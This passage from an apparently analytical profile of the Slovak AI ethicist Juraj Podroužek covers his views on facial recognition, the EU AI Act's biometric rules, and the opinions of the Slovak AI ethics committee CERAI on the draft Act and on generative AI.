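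KInIT discloses these ties, but the 2022 paper doesn't discuss what a facilitator should do when the company under assessment also funds her institute. Close ties also have advantages. Developers will probably speak more openly to colleagues than to an inspector, and the Norwegian researchers, who had no such ties to the program's maker, had to guess at much of what they were scoring. A friendly assessor may even be the better choice for a company that wants to improve its product, but a customer or regulator who relies on the result needs more than a friendly assessment. The 2022 paper includes three rows of one register. If KInIT published complete registers, along with what each company later did about the risks, outsiders could judge the assessments.

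## What has he argued in public, and what part has he had in Slovak AI policy?

Companies go through the team's ethics assessments voluntarily, so Podroužek has to give them reasons to take part. He explained those reasons most fully in an interview with Innovatrics, which sells facial recognition and has funded KInIT, so it had a stake in his answers. The interview probably dates from 2022, because the interviewer mentions that the American tax authority had dropped a facial recognition system, which happened in February of that year, and Podroužek expected the AI Act to take some years yet.

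### Why do more than the law requires?

Podroužek told the company that AI was in a "policy vacuum". The European Commission had proposed a law, but many questions were open, such as who is responsible for what an AI system does. He thought ethics could fill the gap in the meantime, and that companies that acted early could influence later rules.

The interviewer asked why a company that breaks no law should restrict itself. Podroužek called this "the million-dollar question". He said a technology company depends on creative people who already have a sense of right and wrong, and some of them will leave if the company ignores it. Clients will leave too if they find that its declared values are empty. A company that keeps to its values can also use them to sell its products, as food producers do with organic and fair-trade labels, and he thought digital technology could have a similar seal.

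The comparison with food works better for someone choosing an app than for facial recognition at a stadium, because the stadium buys the system and visitors can't pick another brand. The interviewer raised a similar problem, that an airport can just buy the cheapest system. Podroužek replied that universal moral values should guide the buyer, and that experts already agree on the requirements for trustworthy AI. But that agreement doesn't settle what to do when two of the requirements conflict. He had himself called biometrics "a perfect example" of good intentions conflicting with unintended effects, since it can make an airport safer while undermining privacy and dignity.

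### Systems people can understand

In April 2021 he told the Slovak daily Denník N that there was a lot of talk in the EU of leaving decisions about human life and fundamental rights only to "systems that we understand", according to KInIT's summary, *It is a problem if we do not understand how AI works* (2021). He was describing a European debate, though the summary's headline presents the worry as his own. He also said that AI ethics should help engineers recognise moral dilemmas while they are still developing a product, and his team's workshops have the same aim.

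A strict version of this rule would keep a lot of modern AI out of hospitals and courts, because deep learning systems are often hard to explain. The same year, he co-wrote a softer position on the AI Act for KInIT. *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (Mesarčík, Soľárová and colleagues, 2021) admitted that nobody could yet meet transparency requirements in general, and called for developers, especially of high-risk systems, to show that they use the best methods available.

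He discussed transparency again in April 2023, in a video interview with the daily SME. KInIT's *Juraj Podroužek on The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the interview questions, including one on AI's environmental impact, but not his answers.

### Red lines and facial recognition

Podroužek also thinks the law should ban some uses of AI completely, and gave Innovatrics the examples of mass surveillance and manipulation. He thinks no design can make these trustworthy, because nobody can watch the whole public and still respect people's privacy. But he thinks very few uses are like this, even in biometrics. For the rest he prefers a "risk-based approach", in which developers find and address the risks before they sell the system.

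He offered several reasons why facial recognition disturbs people. It comes uncomfortably close, like a stranger in a lift. It also lets people's bodies "talk" for them, an idea he took from the surveillance researcher Avi Marciano, who writes of "mute individuals". And eastern Europeans remember the state spying on them. When the interviewer suggested that all this was instinct rather than reason, Podroužek didn't take up the point and went on to defend red lines. He later said that his team had found over 30 moral and social problems in one facial recognition system.

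In the journal article *Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces* (Solarova et al., 2022), Podroužek and four KInIT colleagues objected that the draft AI Act treated streets, airports, cinemas and office buildings as the same kind of public space. They proposed distinguishing open spaces, such as streets, which anyone can enter, from semi-open spaces, such as airports and stadiums, which may control who comes in and where people may expect an identity check. They compared four uses of facial recognition: identity checks at airports, entry to office buildings, checks on stadium visitors, and monitoring of passers-by on the street. An office system has a fairly predictable set of people to recognise, whereas a street camera mostly captures passers-by. They concluded that a general ban was not inevitable.

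Mesarčík and colleagues had already defended facial recognition on security grounds in 2021, citing sports events and airports. They warned that a general ban would waste an opportunity. They compared facial recognition at an entrance to an identity card that leaves a record each time someone uses it, and thought that data protection law and the final AI Act could deal with the risks.

Many others wanted the ban. The EU's data protection authorities called the risks to privacy "extremely high", according to ITPro's *EU privacy watchdogs call for facial recognition ban in public spaces*. In Slovakia, Amnesty International (2023) told the prime minister, Ľudovít Ódor, in a letter that police forces around the world were using the technology to suppress protests and persecute minorities.

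Podroužek discussed the same dilemma in a two-part interview on *Slovakia Today*, Radio Slovakia International's English-language current affairs programme. In its summaries, the station calls facial recognition cameras in public spaces a potential "red line" for many European countries and says the second part is about the difficult choice for governments. Neither summary gives his conclusion.

The distinction between open and semi-open spaces is useful, but it leaves out what the cameras are for. At Prague's airport, for example, the system compares faces in real time with a police database to find suspects, including people who travel on altered documents, as Pitterlingová explains in *Authorization of Biometric Identification CCTV Systems at Prague Airport*. A passenger expects to show her passport at the border but may not expect the police to check her face while she is buying coffee.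 She also can't easily avoid the airport if she needs to fly, a problem that the 2026 review *Governing Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition in Transport Infrastructures* calls "practical compulsion". The airport is a semi-open space, but the search has much in common with street surveillance.

Podroužek told Innovatrics that biometrics should be allowed at an airport if the operator deals with the risks beforehand. The case for a system like Prague's therefore depends almost entirely on whether its operator did so.

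### What the AI Act prohibits and allows

The final AI Act's limits on facial recognition depend mainly on who uses it and when. The Act generally prohibits the police from using it to identify people in real time in publicly accessible places. A country may allow three exceptions by law: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. The police need approval from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it if they apply within 24 hours.

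The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Clearview, the American company that Podroužek criticised to Innovatrics, built its database this way.

The EU AI Act doesn't ban facial recognition in public places outright. Most such systems count as high-risk, which brings technical requirements, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and a right to an explanation of the system's decisions (Zulehner, 2024). These rules are close to what KInIT recommended in 2021, but they don't apply yet.

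Police used facial recognition cameras at Prague's airport from 2018 and shut them down in August 2025 because of the Act, according to EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*. EDRi is a digital rights network, and one of its members campaigned against the cameras. But danovky.cz reports in *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* that the High Court in Prague has also authorised a facial recognition system at the airport, the first practical use of the Act's exceptions.

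### CERAI and the draft Act

Podroužek's clearest involvement in Slovak AI policy was through CERAI, the standing committee on the ethics and regulation of AI. According to CMS's *AI Strategies in Slovakia*, a government action plan had provided for the committee, partly to deal with liability for damage caused by AI. The Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatisation set it up as an independent advisory body. In May 2021 its members approved a statement of aims, *Východiská a zameranie Stálej komisie pre etiku a reguláciu umelej inteligencie*, in which they promised to give opinions on ethics and regulation, prepare background material for new laws, and help organisations with ethical questions.

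KInIT had at least two people on the committee, including the chair, Bieliková. Other members included Martin Takáč, a computer scientist at Comenius University who helped create a virtual baby called BabyX (ITAPA, *Martin Takáč*), and Erich Šašinka of the AI company EEA (Monitora, 2022).

CERAI adopted its opinion on the draft Act's red lines on 29 March 2022 (CERAI, 2022). Several of its requests resemble KInIT's work. It defines a public space as a place open to the public "without any social selection", which is nearly the same definition as in the article by Solarova and colleagues, which the journal received two days later. KInIT had also asked in 2021 for stricter rules on deepfakes and for rules on machine-written text. Podroužek and Bieliková co-wrote both KInIT texts, so they probably brought these ideas to the committee.

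The requests had mixed success in the Act that the EU adopted in 2024:

| CERAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| The same safeguards and prior approval when police search recorded footage as when they search live video | Separate, looser rules for recorded footage; police usually need approval to search for a particular suspect, but can get it up to 48 hours afterwards |
| A separate category for semi-public spaces | No such category; a place can count as publicly accessible even if it sets conditions for entry |
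| High-risk status for software that makes deepfakes | A duty to disclose deepfakes, but no high-risk status for the software as such |
| A duty to disclose machine-written text that seems human | A duty only for text that informs the public on matters of public interest, with an exception if a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

CERAI also supported a ban on social scoring by anyone, not only public authorities. The wider ban is now law, but it was already in the draft the committee was discussing. The ministry could have used the opinion when Slovakia negotiated with other governments, though it is unclear whether it did. Even where the Act matches a request, many larger organisations were lobbying for similar changes.

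### Generative AI and catastrophic risk

The committee's next major opinion, CERAI's *Stance on the Ethical Questions of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came out in June, during the debate about ChatGPT. It makes thirteen recommendations. CERAI said that companies should tell regulators where their training data comes from, and should not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold this. It said that chatbots should display a notice throughout the conversation that the user is dealing with a machine whose output may be false, and that people who label data and moderate content should get fair pay. CERAI also wanted generative AI to count as high-risk and to go through an outside assessment before release, but the EU instead wrote separate rules for general-purpose models.

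The committee was especially worried about people treating chatbots as human, and about companies that encourage this in their marketing. It also expected users to take some of the blame if they ignore the guidance or share private information despite a warning.

CERAI was more sceptical about catastrophic risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems. CERAI welcomed the debate the letter had started but called a pause ineffective, giving hardly any argument for this view. It also thought that sensational coverage of artificial minds and human extinction was distracting the public and politicians from more pressing harms. This is a reasonable worry because attention is limited, but several of CERAI's own proposals, such as strong security and independent checks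 before release, would help with both kinds of risk.

Podroužek's own view of catastrophic risk isn't clear from any of this. CERAI adopted the text by a written vote and didn't publish how each member voted. In April 2023, weeks after the open letter, he and Bieliková discussed the development of AI on the programme Svet:24, but KInIT's *Mária Bieliková and Juraj Podroužek on current development of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives only the topics. He doesn't seem to have published his own view on the subject since.

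### After CERAI

According to KInIT, Podroužek's committee membership ended in 2025, so older pages that call him a current member, such as his ITAPA biography, are out of date. Neither he nor KInIT has said publicly why it ended, and it is unclear whether the committee is still active.

In 2025 the Slovak government also gave a special envoy for AI the task of supporting "safe, ethical and effective" use of the technology and the power to set up working groups, according to its *Statut splnomocnenca vlady SR pre umelu inteligenciu* (2025). On 8 April 2026 it approved a new Council for Digital Transformation and AI, which TASR's *Government to Set-up New Council for Digital Transformation and AI* (2026) describes as an advisory and coordination body.

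The council's rules, the Slovak government's *Štatút Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky pre digitálnu transformáciu a umelú inteligenciu* (2026), don't mention CERAI or reserve a seat for an ethicist. Most members are state secretaries and other officials. Universities and the Academy of Sciences get one representative each, and civil society organisations in IT get three. The envoy attends without a vote. The council could invite an ethicist or set up a working group, but it isn't required to do either.

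Besides chairing the trustworthy AI committee of the AI Awards until 2026, Podroužek is a member of Z/TK37, the national technical committee for information technology standards. The standards work could matter for policy because the AI Act relies on European standards, most of which are unfinished. KInIT doesn't describe what he has done on Z/TK37.
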